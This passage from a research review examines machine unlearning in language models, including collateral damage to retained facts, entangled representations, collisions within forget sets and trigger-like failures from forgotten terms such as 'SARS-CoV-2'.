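| None | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

AlphaEdit did the most damage of the three methods in both models, as expected from the shared key. Beyond that, the scores are hard to interpret. Both models scored higher on retained facts after unlearning with NPO than before, though they are unlikely to have learned new facts about Einstein. The score counts words shared with the reference answer, so it could rise because a model phrases its answers differently.

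The best evidence that closeness inside the model matters comes from Xu, Qu and colleagues in *What Should LLMs Forget* (October 2026). They measured how far each retained example was from the forget set in the model's representation space, and how much its answer changed after unlearning. Unlearning did more damage to closer examples, as Dolgova and Stich's analysis of regression models predicts.

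Xu and colleagues also tested a remedy based on this pattern. They used reinforcement learning to train models to forget real people, and sampled retained examples near the forget set more often. On facts related to the forgotten people, this raised the retain score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the forgetting score changed by at most half a point. The change in sampling therefore prevented some of the damage to near neighbours, but both retain scores remained far below the original model's 87.6.

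The distances hardly changed during unlearning. For 95 per cent of retained examples, they varied by less than 2.8 per cent, and the distance rankings at different training steps had a correlation of 0.998. This is consistent with the hashing account's assumption that facts keep roughly the same addresses while their values change. The result covers only one method and one subset of the data, and RMU, which deliberately moves hidden vectors, may behave differently.

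### Changing how a model stores its facts

All these studies relate damage to distances that already existed in the models, so close facts could be damaged for some other reason, such as shared answers or vocabulary. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested the cause more directly by training models that differed in how far biology was separated from everything else.

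They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. Articles on biology, about 3.7 per cent of the text, formed the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set for testing, and the rest formed the retain set. To separate biology from other knowledge, they used a procedure called Selective Gradient Masking:

1. In each of the 16 blocks, reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology.
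2. On biology articles, update only the reserved weights.
3. On a random tenth of all other articles, switch the reserved units off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
4. On the remaining articles, train all the weights as usual.

The six models used this procedure for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their training steps. Wybitul and colleagues then averaged the final-layer hidden vectors over each test passage and measured how far the biology passages lay from the others. Separation increased with masking on all three measures they used. The largest change came between 40 and 60 per cent, which split the models into a less separated and a more separated group. As a check, the team measured the separation between the retain and adjacent sets, which the procedure treats alike, and found that it grew only a quarter to a third as much.

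The experiments tested three unlearning methods on every model and compared the damage at equal forgetting, defined as a rise of 0.4 in the loss per token on biology. At that point, the probability of the correct token has fallen by about a third on average. The table gives the damage to the ordinary model, measured as added loss, relative to that in the most separated models.

| Method | How it unlearns | Relative cost on retained text | Relative cost on adjacent subjects |
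|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | Raises the loss on biology while training on retained text | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | Trains on retained text while moving the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times | Slightly higher |
| RMU | Scrambles hidden vectors on biology text | About 4 times | No clear difference |

All six models had the same data and unlearning methods, so these can't explain the differences in damage. This comparison is the closest existing test of the prediction that, with the editing method fixed, damage depends on how a model arranges its facts. Gradient ascent gave the clearest result, because the models fell into the same two groups as in the measurements of separation. With Weight Divergence Regularization, the differences were within the error margins. With RMU, the damage was tiny in all six models,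 and one model with little separation did as well as the most separated ones.

The small effect for Weight Divergence Regularization is consistent with the memory picture. This method never uses the biology articles. It lets the weights drift and maintains only the knowledge it rehearses, so it doesn't write changes at the keys for biology that could spill over to other facts. Separation could still help a little, because rehearsing the retained text would preserve less of the biology. Wybitul and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and their experiment doesn't test it.

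They warn that they couldn't change entanglement alone, because their procedure alters training as a whole and may change other properties of the model. One likely candidate is where the model stores biology knowledge, since the original purpose of Selective Gradient Masking was to concentrate a subject in a small group of weights. The models also began with different losses on biology, so the same rise of 0.4 may remove a larger share of one model's biology knowledge than of another's. Each level of masking has only one trained model, and the five repeats cover only the unlearning runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

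In hashing terms, the experiment is like giving one group of items its own cells. The result supports the idea that shared storage causes part of the damage, but it doesn't test the formulas. The team measured separation at the model's output, averaged over whole passages, not between the keys of individual facts.

### Does the method or the model determine the damage?

RippleBench, however, seems to provide evidence against the hashing account. When Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B, they found almost the same curve of damage against distance as for Llama 3 8B. They conclude that the curve is a property of the unlearning method and not of the base model. If damage depends on the method but not on how a model arranges its keys, every version of the hashing account has a serious problem.

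However, comparing the four models tests this only if they store biology differently, which no one measured. Zephyr 7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, so the two share most of what they learned. All four models learned from large collections of mostly English text, without any procedure to separate subjects. The random baseline would also be similar across the models, because keys have 14,336 entries in the three smaller models and 20,480 in Yi 34B, which makes the typical overlap between random keys only about a sixth smaller in Yi. There is even less evidence for other methods, since the comparison covered RMU on only two of the models and the remaining six methods on only one.

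Both findings can be true if damage is a product of two factors, as in the overlap formula for ROME. The method determines the size of the change, and the arrangement of keys determines how much of that change reaches each of the other facts. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, the method mattered far more than the model. RMU raised the loss on retained text about a hundredth as much as Weight Divergence Regularization did, while the models differed by a factor of about four at most. Among ordinary models with similar storage, nearly all the visible variation would then come from the method.

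Two models with similar average curves could also lose different facts, because the curves show only the share of questions lost at each distance. Testing the six Wikipedia models with questions graded by distance would help to settle whether storage matters. If it does, the same method should produce a steeper or flatter curve depending on how well the model separates biology.

Image generators show a similar pattern. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a concept's internal region in Stable Diffusion overlaps with those of its neighbours, then tested thirteen unlearning methods. No method reliably removed a concept while keeping its neighbours intact. After the most aggressive method was applied, the model still drew 32 per cent of neighbouring concepts correctly when the target was "castle" (overlap 0.27), but only 2 per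 cent when it was "dog" (overlap 0.89). The link between overlap and damage was weaker when the team added five more concepts.

### Collisions within the forget set

Overlap also affects which of the targeted facts a model forgets. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with two bodies of knowledge, the Harry Potter books and US senators from 2000 to 2010. They drew a graph for each, linking people, places and events that appear together in the source text. Each question then received a score based on the entities it names:

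score = Σ (number of mentions) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest prominent entity)

Shah and colleagues score questions to measure how entangled the knowledge is. For example, a question that names Harry Potter once and a character two steps away once scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.7. They tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on 1,200 prompts for each subject.

Before unlearning, the models did better on high-scoring questions, which test better-connected facts. The correlation between score and accuracy was +0.39 to +0.51. The first unlearning method, called WHP after its original use on Harry Potter, trains the model to give generic continuations instead of the real facts. It weakened the correlation to between +0.16 and +0.33. The second method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing other outputs. After this method, the models answered questions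 about better-connected facts correctly less often, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25 across all eight combinations of subject and model.

Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. If a fact shares weights with many others in the forget set, gradient ascent damages it again each time it is applied to one of them. The memory picture gives the same prediction. If a fact's key overlaps by 0.3 with the keys of ten other targets and all the changes point the same way, the fact receives its own change plus 0.3 of each of the others, or four times the change to an isolated fact. With WHP, the better-connected facts may survive because they were already easier to recall and the method alters the stored values less.

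The evidence for this account is mixed. The correlations after gradient ascent are weak, and even the correlation of −0.25 explains only about 6 per cent of the variation. To test for a causal effect, the team rewrote questions to raise or lower their scores without changing their meaning. After gradient ascent, raising the score of low-scoring questions reduced correct answers from 13 to 4 per cent, and lowering the score of high-scoring questions increased them from 37 to 62 per cent. Both changes fit the negative correlation. But before the rewriting, the model answered more of the high-scoring questions correctly (37 per cent) than the low-scoring ones (13 per cent), the opposite of what the correlation would suggest.

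Different ways of asking gave similarly awkward results. Questions that appeal to authority, such as those addressing the model as a Hogwarts records official, had the highest average scores. After gradient ascent, all eight combinations answered them correctly more often than the plain versions, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The score also describes a question's wording, not the model's weights, and naming more people can give the model a hint regardless of its keys. The reversal is a plausible sign of collisions within the forget set, but testing this convincingly would require measuring the overlaps between keys.

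A forget set may also contain material the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls such mismatches between a request and a model's memory *forget-set misalignment*. The study divided the forget set into text the model had memorised and text it had never seen, then calculated how much each part contributed to the first-order increase in the retain loss under gradient ascent. Most of the increase came from the text the model had never seen.

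This resembles a counting Bloom filter, where deleting an item that was never stored lowers other items' counters. Gradient ascent may make the problem worse because it reacts most strongly to text the model predicts badly. If the model gives the correct token probability p, the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a memorised token with p = 0.99 and 0.9 for an unfamiliar one with p = 0.1. A forget set that includes text the model never learned can therefore do more damage than one limited to what the model knows, even if both remove the same facts.

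### Harmless questions that contain a forgotten term

An unlearned model can also fail on a question unrelated to the forget set. This would be a kind of false positive, since the model treats the question as if it belonged to that set. Dang and colleagues looked for such failures by replacing one wrong answer in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", which is a frequent term in the WMDP forget set but was usually an absurd answer to the question.

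They tested several unlearned versions of Zephyr 7B. With the added term, the RMU model was 19 per cent less accurate than the original. Two variants of RMU lost 21 and 30 per cent. Models unlearned with six methods based on preference training, including versions of NPO, lost between 28 and 58 per cent. Standard benchmarks did not reveal this damage. On each of eight general tests of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness, the RMU model scored within 0.8 points of the original.

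Dang and colleagues compare the forgotten terms to the triggers of a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. RMU trains the model to produce a meaningless vector at "SARS-CoV-2", and the model then does so wherever the term occurs. The researchers also found that accuracy on the altered questions fell as they increased c, the constant that sets the vector's length. This fits the rule that damage grows with the size of the change as well as with overlap.

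It is less clear whether these failures count as collisions. The term really is in the forget set, whereas an item that causes a false positive in a Bloom filter was never added to the filter. The model therefore looks up the right key and gets the value that RMU wrote there. The error comes later, when that value affects the answer to a question about something else. This effect doesn't require overlapping keys, and it also appeared in edited models when a prompt contained the edited subject.

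Even without collisions, such failures could be common in long prompts. If one in 1,000 tokens in ordinary text is a trigger, a 100-token prompt has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a 1,000-token prompt has about a 63 per cent chance.

Dang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding random noise to the hidden vectors of the retained text during training. This recovered about a third of the lost accuracy for the RMU model and more than 80 per cent for its two variants. The noise barely changed the scores on WMDP and the original MMLU questions. It makes the model less sensitive to small changes in those vectors, which would probably help against true collisions too, so the recovered accuracy doesn't show which kind of error occurred.

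To find real false positives, a researcher could replace the wrong answer with terms outside the forget set. Some should have keys close to the key for "SARS-CoV-2", such as the names of harmless viruses, and others keys nearly orthogonal to it. If accuracy fell in proportion to the overlap, the errors would be collisions. If it fell only for terms that RMU had trained on, the model would be retrieving the right entry but using it in the wrong place.
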